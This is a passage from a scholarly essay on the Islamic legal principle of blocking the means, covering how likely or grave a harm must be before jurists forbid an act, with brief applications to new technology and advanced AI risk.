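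His other argument comes from revealed texts that block a means to harm, above all the verse against insulting idols (Quran 6:108). According to the account he repeats, the idolaters had threatened to insult God in return. Speaking against idols was not wrong in itself, and the Muslims who did it didn't want anyone to insult God, but they had to stop because of how other people would respond.

The verse is good evidence that the law may restrain one person because of what another will freely choose to do, but it is less helpful on how likely that choice has to be. The idolaters had announced what they would do and could do it at any moment without effort, and few predicted harms come with that kind of warning. The verse therefore supports forbidding an act when harm is very likely, but it can't show that a jurist may forbid one when harm is merely common. A jurist who distrusts the whole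 doctrine of blocking the means could add that God himself forbade the insults, and that scholars have no comparable authority to base new prohibitions on their own predictions.

Even where al-Shatibi would forbid the sale, he treats the grape seller as wanting a profit, not as wanting people to drink. If the seller is at fault, it is for carelessness, which al-Shatibi ranks below the fault of the man who dug behind the door. He thinks jurists disagree about such cases because some accept an act that typically leads to harm as a substitute for the intention to cause it, while others require the intention itself. The Hanbalis had a similar dispute over selling grape juice, in which most of the school would forbid the sale only if the seller knew the buyer's plan.

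### Credit sales that may hide interest

Al-Shatibi's last class covers harm that happens often, but not in most cases. His example is a group of transactions known as deferred sales.

A lender can get round the ban on interest through two sales. Suppose he sells a bolt of cloth for ten coins, payable in a month, and then buys it back for five coins in cash. The buyer now has five coins and owes ten in a month, as if he had borrowed five at 100% interest. A Maliki teaching text from the University of Tlemcen in Algeria uses the same figures and lists other forbidden results that people can reach in this way, such as a swap of one debt for another or a delayed exchange of currencies. The text forbids sales of this kind even if the two parties did not intend a forbidden result, because people who make them often do.

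Some of these people are honest. A man may buy cloth for his shop and learn the next day that his father is ill and he needs cash to travel. The original seller may be the only person nearby who wants the cloth, and may offer less because he has to find another customer. A judge looking at the record of the two sales could not tell this man from someone disguising a loan.

The argument for permitting the sales, which al-Shatibi associates with al-Shafi'i and others, is that buying and selling are lawful, and a jurist should forbid a lawful sale only if he knows, or at least has good reason to believe, that it will lead to something forbidden. He has no such grounds here, because the parties may or may not be hiding a loan and no indicator makes either more likely. It would also be wrong to call the parties careless, as a man who sells grapes to a winemaker might be, because they had no particular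 reason to expect harm. On this view, it would be unjust to forbid the man with the sick father a lawful sale because other people have abused such sales.

Al-Shafi'i accepted some reasoning of this type. *Theory and Application of Sadd al Dhara'i'*, an article on his school, describes him as using blocking the means as part of analogy, while some other scholars rejected it. A jurist who confines blocking the means to analogy would have to show that a new case resembles one the texts already forbid, and a record of frequent abuse alone would not be enough.

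Malik forbade the sales. *The Tenth Source*, an introduction to the principle of means, says that he often relied on the principle and that Ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, closely resembled him in this. Al-Shatibi argues on Malik's behalf that intention is hard to prove, so a rule against disguised loans that required proof of it would catch only people who confessed. But a judge can observe that a certain pattern of sales is often used to disguise loans. Malik therefore used this frequency as a substitute for proof of intention.

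The law uses such substitutes elsewhere. Earlier in the same part of the book, al-Shatibi considers a man who drinks wine and stays sober. Wine is forbidden because it clouds the mind. This man's mind is clear, but he receives the same punishment as a drunkard. The law punishes drinking, which anyone can witness, rather than the loss of reason that usually follows. Malik's supporters would say the honest seller is in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because wine usually intoxicates people, whereas most of these sales are assumed to be innocent.

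Al-Shatibi therefore looks for texts in which the harm was common but not usual. The Prophet forbade people to steep dates and raisins together, and to make drinks in gourds, hollowed trunks and pitch-coated jars, where the contents could ferment without anyone noticing. When one man asked permission to use a certain vessel, the Prophet replied that the man would then make it like this, and gestured with his hand. Al-Shatibi takes this to mean that people do not stop at the permitted limit in such matters. He adds the prohibitions on an unrelated man and woman being alone together, on women travelling without a male relative, and on building mosques over graves. He thinks these acts often lead to harm, but not in most cases.

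Al-Shatibi concludes that the law is built on caution and on guarding against whatever might lead to harm. But a few pages earlier he says that an act stays permitted if it rarely leads to harm, so this caution applies only when harm is common. Without that limit, the principle would justify forbidding almost anything.

An opponent could reasonably reply that the Prophet made these prohibitions, and that it doesn't follow that jurists may make more on the same pattern. Most jurists also consider the ban on vessels temporary, because in another hadith the Prophet allowed every kind of vessel so long as nobody drank an intoxicant. If they are right, the example supports a precaution for a community still giving up wine better than it supports a permanent rule.

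Malik's case seems strongest where permitting an act would make the harm more common. Once lenders know that a pair of sales is a safe way to collect interest, more of them will use it, and a practice that was abused one time in three may soon be abused most of the time. The same worry arose in the case of the man with the vessel. Wells are different, because permitting one doesn't make people more likely to fall into it. Al-Shafi'i's objection is harder to answer where permission doesn't encourage the harm.

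Still, the dispute shows that not every jurist requires preponderant belief as a minimum. Malik and his followers would block a harm that was less likely than not. But they asked for evidence that it was frequent, and al-Shatibi doesn't say how frequent it must be.

This looks inconsistent with the percentage gloss, in which anything below 50% is a remote possibility. Suppose 30% of the paired sales in a town are disguised loans. A judge who looks at one of them should think it probably honest, but he may be quite certain that the practice as a whole produces many hidden loans. Malik was making a rule for the practice. A jurist who was asked only about the one sale, and went by the grade of his belief about it, could reach the opposite answer from the same facts.

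### Two other ways of sorting means

Al-Qarafi, writing about a century before al-Shatibi, sorted means by whether jurists agreed on them. They agreed on forbidding people to dig wells in roads that Muslims use, to poison Muslims' food, or to insult idols in front of someone known to insult God in return. They agreed on permitting people to grow grapes despite the risk of wine, and to live in neighbouring houses despite the risk of adultery. They disagreed about deferred sales. Likelihood seems to explain much of this, but al-Qarafi classified means by jurists' opinions and gave no measure of likelihood. Abdul Majid, in *Al-Dhara'iʿ In Ijtihad According To Al-Qarāfiyy And Al-Shāṭibiyy*, compares the two men and concludes that a jurist must be expert in the method before using it. Ibn al-Qayyim considered more than frequency in his four classes. The first is acts that are harmful by nature,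 such as drinking wine. The second is permitted acts used to reach a forbidden end, such as marrying a woman only so that her former husband can take her back. The third is permitted acts that usually lead to a harm greater than their benefit, such as insulting idols in front of idolaters. The fourth is permitted acts that may lead to harm but do more good, such as telling the truth to a tyrant. He would allow this even if trouble was likely, because the benefit was greater. Al-Shatibi's classes would not by themselves give that answer, since they are based on how often harm occurs and not on how it compares with the good.

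### Whether the classes apply to public harm

In this passage, al-Shatibi applies the four classes of likelihood (certain, preponderant, frequent and rare) only to harm that falls on particular people. He treats public harm separately, asking whether the person can be compensated for giving up the act. Applying the four classes to a danger that threatens a whole society, including a catastrophe caused by AI, therefore extends them beyond his use of them here.

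This probably still requires public harm to have some degree of likelihood. Otherwise, a neighbour could close a bakery by imagining that its oven might one day burn down the town, as long as he could raise the money to compensate the baker. Al-Shatibi also describes public harm as something that follows from the act, and his examples fit that description. When traders buy up a caravan's goods outside the town, for instance, the people in the market lose the chance to buy them at the first price.

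The branch reads more naturally as a rule about who should bear a loss once a jurist has established that there will be one. The jurist still needs a standard for establishing the loss, and the four classes are the obvious candidate. Al-Shatibi's reasons for them are quite general. If no benefit is free of harm and the law goes by what usually happens, both points should apply to a town's water supply as much as to one man's well.

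His own examples also blur the line between public and particular harm. He lists selling weapons to an enemy at war under particular harm, though it endangers a population and not just a few identifiable people. In the same place he cites the Prophet's decision to spare the hypocrites in Medina, which protected the reputation of the whole Muslim community. He probably would not have used these cases if he had meant to keep public harm strictly separate from likelihood.

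The rule about craftsmen suggests that the standard for public harm may still be lower. The early Muslims held tailors liable without finding that most of them were thieves. The law still presumed that tailors were honest, but customers in general could not protect themselves against the dishonest ones. If that reasoning extends to other public harms, a jurist could act on a danger that was real but less likely than not, at least where he was imposing a burden people could bear and not closing down a trade. Al-Shatibi doesn't draw this conclusion. He cites the craftsmen to show that the public comes before the individual, and doesn't discuss how many of them were dishonest.

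His condition about compensation matters on either reading. The owner of a field can be compensated with money, but a patient who is denied a treatment because its manufacture endangers the public may lose his life. Under al-Shatibi's rule, the individual's right comes first when the loss cannot be compensated. A jurist judging a public danger would therefore have to consider what each person would lose as well as how likely the danger was.

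### Which type of act to count

Only types of act have frequencies. A single sale of grapes either ends in wine or doesn't, so a jurist who says that it "usually" does is comparing it with other sales. Whether this is true depends on which sales the jurist chooses.

Suppose a market records 1,000 sales of grapes in a year, and buyers make wine from the grapes in 60 of them. Winemakers made 50 of the purchases, and 48 of those led to wine, compared with 12 of the other 950. A farmer who sells a basket to a winemaker can be described as selling grapes, which leads to wine 6% of the time, or as selling grapes to a winemaker, which leads to wine 96% of the time. Both descriptions are correct, but harm might count as rare under the first and is plainly preponderant under the second.

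Al-Shatibi's examples suggest how he would choose. He distinguishes a well behind a dark doorway from one that people seldom come near, rather than asking how often wells in general injure people. He also specifies who is buying the grapes and the weapons. In each case he includes the circumstances that the person could see and that affect the result. The farmer knows that his customer makes wine, so the 6% figure, which ignores this, is the wrong one for him.

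Deferred sales are different because a judge can't see what matters most, which is whether the seller is honest or a disguised lender. If he could, the frequency of disguised loans would be zero among the first group and 100 percent among the second, leaving nothing to argue about. Since he can't, he has to group all the sellers together and accept a frequency somewhere in between. New evidence can split such a group. If nearly all disguised loans turned out to be made by professional moneylenders, a jurist could forbid moneylenders to make these sales and let everybody else make them.

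A type can also be too narrow. The farmer might say that no sale to this winemaker, on a Tuesday, from the eastern side of his vineyard, has ever led to wine, which is true only because no such sale has ever taken place. The type must be defined by details that plausibly affect what the buyer will do.

How likely a harm seems also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose one passer-by in 10,000 falls into a certain well, and 20,000 people pass it each year. If the falls are independent, the chance that at least one person falls in during the year is about 86%. A jurist who counts passers-by will call the harm rare, while one who counts wells will call it preponderant. Al-Shatibi's wording favours counting wells, because the act he has to judge is digging, and he asks whether digging in that place usually leads to anyone falling in. Walking past the well is a separate decision, and the risk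 to each person who makes it is small.

Jurists in al-Shatibi's time had to estimate these frequencies from general experience. Shamsuddin (2024), in *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ*, discusses using statistics to judge how strongly an act tends to lead to harm. Good records would settle many disagreements about how often something happens, but a jurist would still have to decide which records to use, and there are none for an act that nobody has performed before. The first person to dig a well in a new district can use records of wells elsewhere, but someone who builds a machine unlike any earlier one would first have to argue about what it resembles.

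## The rule that harm may not be presumed

When there is no record of how often an act leads to harm, a jurist still has to decide whether people may do it in the meantime. Islamic law usually permits the act and requires whoever fears the harm to produce evidence of it. This rule, that harm may not be presumed, is based on four older maxims.

### Four maxims and a summary

"Certainty is not removed by doubt" is the broadest of them. Mishkah's *Normative Legal Maxims* (2013), a teaching compilation from an Islamic university in North America, includes an estimate that more than three quarters of Islamic law can be derived from this maxim. The maxim's best-known source is a hadith about a man who kept imagining that he had broken wind while praying, which would have ended his ritual purity. The Prophet said that the man should not leave the prayer unless he heard a sound or smelled something.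 The man had been certain of his purity when he began, and a feeling that he might have lost it was not enough to set that certainty aside.

Article 74 of the *Ottoman Civil Code*, or Mecelle, is the maxim "No weight is given to imagination." The code turned Hanafi rules on contracts and property into numbered articles from 1869 onwards. Mishkah illustrates the maxim with creditors who prove their debts by witnesses. They are paid even though anyone can imagine some fact that would refute their claims.

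A possibility can count, however, when it arises from evidence. Suppose a dying man admits that he owes money to one of his heirs. An admission normally proves a debt, but a man near death may invent a debt to give a favourite child more than the legal share. His illness is a reason to suspect this, so Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, would not rely on the admission. If a healthy man said the same thing, the suspicion would be mere imagination. Mishkah reports that al-Shafi'i and Abu Hanifa's two leading students did not share the principle.

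Al-Soswa illustrates "the rare carries no ruling" by quoting Ibn Abd al-Salam on water that has stood in the sun in metal vessels in a hot country. Jurists thought it occasionally harmed people. Ibn Abd al-Salam disliked its use when other water was available, but required people to use it when there was none, because it was nearly always safe. So the rare harm did count a little, enough to decide against using the water when people lost nothing by avoiding it.

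The fourth maxim is that things are permitted until somebody shows otherwise. Mishkah's example is a newly discovered food, which Muslims may eat. The main proof text is Quran 2:29, according to which God created everything on earth for people. Jurists do not apply this default to acts of worship, which are forbidden unless God has prescribed them, or to sexual relations, which are forbidden outside the forms the law allows. A man who does not know whether a woman is lawful for him must investigate before marrying her.

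Judging by the standard lists, "harm may not be presumed" is not a classical maxim. It is not among the ninety-nine maxims at the head of the Ottoman code or those that Mishkah groups under certainty and doubt. The classical maxim about harm is "no harm and no reciprocating harm", which forbids people to injure one another but leaves open how to establish that an injury has happened or will happen. The nearest equivalent is Article 9 of the Ottoman code, under which a judge presumes that anything which might have arisen later, including an injury, has not arisen.

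The phrase is therefore best treated as a modern summary, which is fair for most disputes in court but has no authority of its own. The Ottoman code's drafters warned that a judge needed more explicit authority than even the classical maxims to decide a case, and that a few of the maxims had exceptions.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a man burns his neighbour's store of grain. The neighbour says it was worth 100 coins, and the man says 60. Under Article 8 of the *Ottoman Civil Code*, the judge accepts the lower figure unless the neighbour proves the other 40, because the law starts by assuming that people owe nothing. Article 9 similarly requires an investor to prove that a business made a profit if the partner who supplied the labour denies it.

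The burden of proof can also fall on the person resisting a claim. A debtor who admits that he borrowed money but says he repaid it must prove the repayment, since both sides agree that the debt once existed. The rule presumes that the last established state of affairs continues, whichever party that helps.

Disputes between neighbours are closer to the question of feared harm. Al-Soswa mentions a man who builds a bathhouse among homes, another who opens a bakery among perfume sellers, and a tanner whose smell lowers the rents next door. Owners may normally use their property as they like, within the limits of custom. Ibn Abd al-Barr, an 11th-century Maliki, held that a harm must be removed when it is plain, when its effect lasts and when people have reason to fear that it will continue. His example was smoke from an oven or a bathhouse. A neighbour who objects before the oven is built has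 no smoke to point to and must argue from the effects of other ovens.

The existing state also loses its protection once somebody has proved an injury. Article 6 leaves very old arrangements as they are, but under Article 7 an injury is never protected by its age. A household whose drain has fouled a public road for a century can't defend the drain on the grounds that it is old.

### Why jurists distrust imagined harms

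One reason for this rule is to protect people from their own scruples. Muslims have long known a condition called *waswas*, in which a person cannot stop doubting whether he has washed or prayed properly. *Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt* reports a conversation between the Shi'i imam Ja'far al-Sadiq and his student Zurarah, who asked whether dozing off for a moment ends a person's purity. The imam said it does not as long as the ear and heart are awake. When Zurarah asked about someone who fails to notice something moving beside him, the imam replied that the person remains pure unless he is certain he slept. There is no end to such cases, and a rule that required an answer to each would have left nobody able to pray.

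Communities can have the same trouble, and it leads them to prohibit things needlessly. Mishkah quotes a hadith in which the Prophet called the worst offender among Muslims the man whose question about a permitted thing causes it to be forbidden. An Islam Online article about the conditions for recognising a benefit gives two modern examples of jurists neglecting the public good: the prohibition of the printing press in the Muslim world, and the ban on radio broadcasting in Saudi Arabia early in the twentieth century.

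These examples show that a mistaken prohibition can do serious harm. They are weaker evidence that fears about new technology are usually mistaken, because they include only inventions that almost everyone now accepts. Asbestos and leaded petrol also spread around the world while people were still arguing about whether they were dangerous. To know how far to trust such fears, one would have to count both kinds of case.

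*Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt* also appeals to common practice. People everywhere rely on what they know until something shows them that it has changed, and the chapter adds that swallows do the same when they fly 6,000 miles back to an old nest. This argument is good where things mostly stay the same, but less persuasive where conditions are changing quickly, because the old nest may be gone.

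### Al-Soswa's condition for future harms

Al-Soswa applies this distrust of imagined harm to predictions by requiring that a future harm be certain or preponderantly likely before it changes a ruling. He sorts outcomes much as al-Shatibi does, but into three classes: certain, likely and rare.

The likely class includes two kinds of harm, though the condition suggests only one. The first is harm that usually follows, which he treats as equivalent to certain harm. The second is harm that follows often but not usually, as in the deferred sales that Malik forbade. He reports that most scholars take this second kind into account too. Ibn Taymiyya would forbid an act that often leads to something forbidden, unless it had a greater benefit. Ibn Abd al-Salam wrote that the law sometimes guards against what is frequent as it does against what is certain. Some Shafi'is and Hanafis disagreed.

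So the condition as al-Soswa words it is stricter than the majority view he reports a few pages later, and he does not reconcile the two. Perhaps he regards a frequent harm as likely for the practice as a whole, which would explain why he classes it under likelihood. But the exception is of little use to a critic of an untried technology, who has no past cases to count.

He also requires the outcome to be definite. The jurist must describe the harm and estimate its size without relying on unstable guesswork. Al-Soswa takes an example from Ibn Ashur, a 20th-century Tunisian scholar. A hadith forbids a man to propose to a woman who already has a proposal from another Muslim. Read literally, this would bar all other suitors as soon as one man had proposed, even if she had given him no encouragement. Ibn Ashur thought the first suitor's injury at that stage was too variable to count, since not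 everyone would feel it, whereas the harm to the woman and the other men was definite.

One of al-Soswa's proof texts does not clearly meet the condition. The Prophet was praying in his room at night, and people outside saw him over its low wall and joined in. They did this for two or three nights, and then he did not come out. He later explained that he had feared the night prayer would become obligatory for them. Commentators disagree about how he thought this would happen. Some suggest that God would impose the prayer, and others that people would come to believe it was a duty. Nothing in the report shows that he considered either outcome likelier than not.

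If he did not, the hadith suggests that a less likely harm can be a reason to hold back. But he was giving up something optional of his own, and people lost little because they could still pray at home. This differs considerably from forbidding other people to do what the law permits, where al-Soswa's worry about altering God's law is strongest.

### Al-Qarafi on following the rare

Al-Qarafi collected exceptions to the maxim about rarity in *al-Furuq* ("Distinctions"), a book about legal rules that look alike but differ. He starts from the principle that the law normally follows what is usual. For example, travellers may shorten their prayers because travel is usually tiring, even if their own journey is not. He then lists many cases in which the law follows what is rare instead.

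In one case, a divorced woman gives birth up to five years after the divorce, the longest pregnancy that many Maliki jurists thought possible. Al-Qarafi accepted that adultery was a much more common explanation than such a long pregnancy, but the law still attributes the child to the former husband. He explained this as a mercy that keeps people's private lives hidden and protects their honour.

Another case is the mud in the streets after rain. It usually contains filth, because animals pass through it and people walk in it wearing shoes they have worn in latrines. A man with mud on his clothes may still pray without washing them, as if the mud were clean. Al-Qarafi reasons similarly about cloth woven by people who take no care over ritual purity. He warns that before ruling by what is usual, a jurist must check whether the law has set it aside in that type of case.

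These examples count against any simple claim that Islamic law follows the probabilities, but they don't support forbidding an act because of a rare harm. In each of them, the law chooses an improbable innocent explanation over a probable guilty one, which makes life easier by letting a child keep a father or sparing a worshipper a wash. Al-Qarafi's reason was mercy, and a prohibition adds a burden, so a jurist would need a different argument to extend this reasoning to improbable dangers.

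### From past facts to future harms

The maxims about proof grew largely out of disputes over whether something had already happened. Rabb's *Doubt in Islamic Law* traces one of them, which tells judges to avoid criminal punishments in cases of doubt. Jurists used it to explain older cases and then applied it to later ones. Rabb begins with a story in which a patrol finds a man standing over a corpse with a bloody knife. He confesses, and the caliph Ali sentences him to death. Before the execution, another man comes forward and says he is the killer. The first man turns out to be a butcher who had just slaughtered a cow and confessed because he thought nobody would believe he was innocent.

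Rabb thinks the story is probably apocryphal, but it shows what kind of doubt these rules were made for. Somebody knew who had killed the man, so it was useful to wait in case the truth came out. Waiting doesn't help in the same way with an accident that has not happened yet, because nobody can come forward with the truth about it.

*Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt* lists four conditions for applying its maxim. There must be certainty at the outset and a later doubt about whether it continues. Both must concern the same matter, and a religious duty must depend on the answer. An unpaid debt meets all four. Suppose instead that a landowner wants to build a dam above a village, and an engineer fears a flood in ten years. The village is certainly dry today, but the engineer's doubt is about a later time. On a strict reading, the certainty and the doubt therefore concern different matters,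 so the maxim does not apply.

A defender of the maxim could say that it applies to the village's safety in general, which is certain now and should be presumed to continue. That seems right as long as nothing happens to disturb that safety, but the dam might. Presuming that the village will stay safe whatever the landowner builds is rather like presuming that a man is still ritually pure after he has gone to bed for the night.

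The standard of proof is also hard to apply to future harms. In a ruling about sleep, Ja'far al-Sadiq told Zurarah that only another certainty can dispel a certainty. A debtor can sometimes meet that standard by producing a receipt, but no forecast can. A jurist who applied it literally to the future would have to ignore almost every warning, including those about selling weapons to an enemy. Al-Soswa avoids this by accepting preponderant belief instead of certainty, which is sensible but is a weaker standard than the imam's.

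The maxims about imagination and rarity apply more easily to future events, since they concern the evidence for a claim and how often something happens, whether or not it lies in the past. A flood that somebody has merely imagined deserves no more weight than an imagined objection to a creditor's witnesses. But if the engineer has found cracks in the rock where the dam will stand, his fear is based on evidence, like the suspicion about the dying man's admission, and so isn't mere imagination. The flood may still be unlikely, and al-Soswa's condition might still exclude it.

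Even then, the two cases differ in whether a mistake can be discovered. If a judge makes a debtor pay and the receipt turns up a year later, the judge can order the money returned. But if a jurist forbids the dam, nobody will ever find out whether it would have burst, so the landowner can always claim that the danger was imaginary.

### The existing state when a technology is new

A presumption in favour of the existing state is only useful if people agree on what that state is. Al-Qarafi reports that jurists agree on treating a doubtful thing as though it did not exist, but disagreed about how this applies to a man who is certain that he washed for prayer and unsure whether he has since lost his purity. Al-Shafi'i treated the loss of purity as the doubtful thing, so the man may pray. Malik started from the man's certain duty to pray in a state of purity. He treated it as doubtful whether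 praying now would fulfil that duty, so the man has to wash again.

An argument about a new technology can begin from the same two starting points. Its developer can say that making things is permitted, and that he has no obligation to anyone until a critic proves harm. The people who would live with it can reply that they are safe now, and that the developer should show they will stay safe because he is proposing the change. Both are asking the jurist to preserve an existing state.

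The maxim about permission favours the developer, and Mishkah's example of a newly discovered food seems to fit it. But al-Razi wrote in *al-Mahsul* that beneficial things are permitted by default and harmful things are forbidden by default. Someone holding an unfamiliar berry can't tell which default applies until he knows whether it is poisonous, which is what he wanted the rule to settle. Most jurists would probably say that anything with an apparent use counts as beneficial until evidence shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof back on the critic. But the berry is an easy case because one person can try a little of it before anyone serves it to a town.

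The existing state also changes over time. Before a company releases an advanced AI system, critics can appeal to a world that manages without it. Ten years later, hospitals and businesses may depend on it, so anyone who wants to withdraw it will be proposing a change. The presumption would then favor keeping the system, even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger. A jurist could limit this shift by asking exactly what has been in use. Ten years without incident are evidence about that system, but they do not establish an existing state of safety for a more capable one that the company has yet to train.

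## Whether a graver harm needs less proof in Sunni law

The standards of proof described so far do not depend on how bad the feared harm would be. Al-Soswa requires certainty or preponderant belief before a future harm changes a ruling, whether the danger is a spoiled harvest or a drowned village. This is a fixed threshold, meaning that a harm counts only above a set likelihood. Few people make their own decisions this way. Someone who takes an umbrella only when rain is likely will still refuse a mushroom that has a one in ten chance of being poisonous.

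Sunni jurists did not settle the question in general terms, so their views have to be worked out from rulings in which lives were at stake and from a few remarks about how benefits and harms compare.

### A pilgrim who has to cross the sea

Muslims must make the pilgrimage to Mecca once in their lives if they are able. The Quran (3:97) places the duty on whoever can find a way there, and jurists counted a reasonably safe route as part of being able. Many pilgrims could only get there by sea, at the risk of shipwreck.

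| School | Safety likelier | Drowning likelier | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | He must go | No duty to go | No duty to go |
| Maliki | He must go | No duty to go | No duty, according to some later commentators |
| Shafi'i | He must go | He may not sail | No duty, and on the stronger view he may not sail |
| Hanbali | He must go | No duty to go | Disputed, but Ibn Qudama saw no duty |

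Most of the schools had dissenters from these main views. The standard Maliki manual, by the 14th-century jurist Khalil ibn Ishaq, treats the sea like the land unless loss is more likely than safety, which taken literally would still require the pilgrim to sail at even odds. Among the Hanbalis, Abu Ya'la reportedly held that he had to go in that case, while Ibn Qudama excused him. Ibn al-Jawzi, another Hanbali, thought a sensible person must avoid any road on which death and safety are equally likely. Ibn Taymiyya agreed, and added that a man who died on such a road had helped to kill himself and was no martyr.

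The jurists probably did not mean to set a fixed threshold at 50%, though the table looks like one, because that would oblige a man to sail with a 40% chance of drowning. Hanafis spoke of safety on voyages from places where people customarily sailed, and merchants would soon abandon a route that lost four ships in ten. "Safety is likelier" probably described a route on which ships normally arrived, with a risk far below 40%.

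When the evidence of harm was evenly balanced, the woman with a fever still had to wash, but most jurists let the pilgrim stay at home. He may need less proof because drowning is worse than a fever, but the difference may also depend on whether the duty exists yet. A safe route is one of the conditions that create the duty of pilgrimage, so a man who can't establish that the route is safe has no duty yet. The sick woman already has a duty to wash and is asking for an exemption from it.

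The Shafi'i ruling is better evidence that the gravity of a harm matters, because it forbids the voyage as well as excusing the pilgrim from it. Al-Nawawi, the 13th-century jurist whose works became authoritative in the school, preferred the view that a man may not sail when he is as likely to drown as to arrive safely. Yet al-Shafi'i himself permitted the credit sales that might hide a loan at interest. An even chance of drowning therefore rules out a voyage, while an even chance of usury leaves a sale lawful. The obvious difference is the size of the harm, but it may not be the only one. Forbidding the sale would also mean suspecting the parties of dishonesty, and forbidding the voyage involves no such suspicion.

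Still, al-Nawawi went no lower than even odds. Although death is about the worst harm one person can suffer in this world, none of these rulings requires a pilgrim to stay home because of a one-in-a-hundred chance of drowning.

### Ibn Abd al-Salam on belief and precaution

Ibn Abd al-Salam came closer than most jurists to saying that the required likelihood varies. In *al-Fawa'id fi Ikhtisar al-Maqasid*, a short book about benefits and harms, he writes that the likely beliefs people act on are strong, weak or middling, depending on the sanctity of the benefit or harm and how pressing the need is.

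He doesn't say in which direction. A graver matter might call for a stronger belief, as when Islamic law requires four witnesses to adultery, which carries severe penalties, but only two for a debt. Or it might allow people to act on a weaker one, as with the mushroom. The two readings are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A judge should want more proof that a grave harm is deserved before inflicting it, while a traveller trying to escape one can reasonably act on less.

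In another passage, Ibn Abd al-Salam writes that if we suppose there is a harm, and no pure or greater benefit comes with it, we take precautions to avert it. His verb for "suppose" comes from the same root as *wahm*, the word for remote possibility, so he apparently thought that even a weakly supported harm could be a reason to act.

Read broadly, the passage would let a large enough imagined disaster outweigh every ordinary benefit, because it compares the benefit with the supposed harm without discounting the harm for being unlikely. There are good reasons to read it more narrowly.

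The sentence before it applies the same rule to supposed benefits: if we suppose a benefit without a pure or greater harm accompanying it, we take precautions to obtain it. Someone who wants to forbid a new medicine because it might poison people can quote the sentence on harms, while its inventor, who thinks it might cure them, can quote the one on benefits. Elsewhere in the book, Ibn Abd al-Salam says that very few benefits and harms rest on doubt or remote possibility. He says that *wara'*, the scrupulousness of a pious person who gives up things that are probably lawful, does rest mostly on remote possibility. A person may practise *wara'* himself, but it doesn't follow that he may impose it on others.

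The narrow reading also fits his ruling on sun-heated water in metal vessels. On this reading, weak evidence of harm can change a decision when avoiding the harm requires almost no sacrifice.

He is much clearer that the size of a benefit or harm matters. Someone who saves a thousand believers by a single act earns a thousand rewards, and someone who destroys a thousand bears a thousand sins. Quantity can even reverse the usual ranking of goods. Gold is more precious than silver, but a hundredweight of silver takes priority over one gold coin, and a thousand cotton garments take priority over one of silk.

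The size of a benefit or harm can also change a ruling. A truce with an enemy protects Muslim lives but, in his view, leaves unbelief in place. He allows a truce of four months, forbids one longer than a year, and reports disagreement about anything in between. When Muslims are weak and afraid, however, they may agree to ten years, because the truce then benefits them enough to justify leaving unbelief in place for longer. He doesn't mention how likely an attack would be.

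### Extreme danger as a measure of a means

Abdul Majid reasons similarly about blocking the means. He divides a means into the act, the forbidden result and the link between them. The link must be strong enough for a jurist to base a prohibition on it. He measures its strength by the number of cases in which the act leads to the result, or by the degree of danger when this is extremely high.

His example of a harm that nobody intends is a farmer who sprays poison on vegetables to kill insects. The purpose is lawful, and the farmer may spray unless he can expect somebody to die of poisoning.

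Abdul Majid also ranks the results from most to least harmful: harm to religion, to life, to the intellect and to property. He considers harm to many people worse than harm to a few. He says that the strength of a link should be judged by the harmfulness of the result as well as by frequency. Al-Shatibi's four classes of likelihood go by frequency alone. If a spray fatally poisoned one customer in ten thousand, the harm would be rare on al-Shatibi's scale, at least when counted by customer, but on Abdul Majid's account the jurist would also have to consider that the harm is death.

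It is unclear how far this goes. Abdul Majid gives no figure and cites no classical ruling in which the danger was extreme and the likelihood low. His farmer must stop because a death can be expected, and he warns that the expectation must be strong enough to support a prohibition. His definition of blocking the means also requires a strong belief that the act will lead to something forbidden. The most natural reading is that extreme danger lowers the frequency of harm a jurist needs, but he must still show that the act causes the harm.

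The rule that made craftsmen pay for lost goods follows the ordinary standard of proof, if Hussein Hamid Hassan's explanation in *فقه المصلحة وتطبيقاته المعاصرة* ("The Jurisprudence of Benefit and Its Modern Applications") is right. On his account, as long as most craftsmen were honest, a customer who accused one had to prove it. Once dishonesty became usual, a craftsman who said he had lost a customer's cloth innocently was claiming something unusual, so the burden of proof moved to him. The rule would then be no evidence that a public harm needs less proof, although it seemed to suggest this.

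Hassan says that a jurist who compares an act's harm with its benefit should consider how widely each would spread. A public harm therefore counts for more once the jurist accepts that it will happen, but this doesn't settle how sure he must be before accepting that.

### Captives in front of an army

The strictest standard comes from Abu Hamid al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i jurist and theologian who died in 1111. When no specific text supported a public benefit, he required the benefit to be necessary, certain and universal, as Mtupah explains in *The Theory of Al-Masalih Al-Mursalah in Islamic Law* (1990). He accepted that the law protects five things: religion, life, reason, offspring and property. But he discussed arguments from public benefit under the heading of suspect sources, and wrote that anyone who makes law on that basis alone has invented it, as Ebrahim Moosa recounts in a chapter of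 *Islamic Legal Thought* (Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky, 2013).

Al-Ghazali's example in *al-Mustasfa* is an enemy army that advances behind a row of innocent Muslim captives. The defenders can stop the army only by shooting through the captives. If they hold their fire, the enemy will conquer the country and kill all the Muslims, including the captives. Al-Ghazali allowed the defenders to shoot. He argued that the captives would die in either case, and that a law meant to prevent killing is also meant to reduce it when prevention is impossible.

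The Quran (6:151) forbids taking a life without just cause. Hassan reconciles the ruling with this verse by arguing that the verse is a general prohibition, and that a benefit supported by other texts can limit its scope. Such a benefit could not override a text about the specific case. Mtupah illustrates this limit with the story of an emir of Muslim Spain who had slept with his wife during the daytime in Ramadan and asked jurists how to atone. Yahya al-Laythi told him to fast for two consecutive months. The law also allowed him to free a slave or feed sixty poor people, but Yahya reasoned that a rich man would find these so easy that he would repeat the offence every day. Muslim scholars rejected this sensible reasoning because the texts already specified the penalty.

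Al-Ghazali's conditions exclude cases that look very similar. If an enemy inside a fortress holds a Muslim in front of the wall, the besiegers may not shoot the Muslim, because they can do without the fortress and are not certain to take it.

Al-Ghazali forbade the passengers of a sinking boat to throw one person overboard, even if everyone would otherwise drown. Saving their lives is a necessity, and their deaths may be as certain as a military defeat, but they are a limited number, and their deaths would not destroy the whole community. No one passenger is already marked out to die either, so they would have to choose by lot, and he found no basis in the law for drawing lots over a life. For the same reasons, starving travellers may not kill and eat one of their companions.

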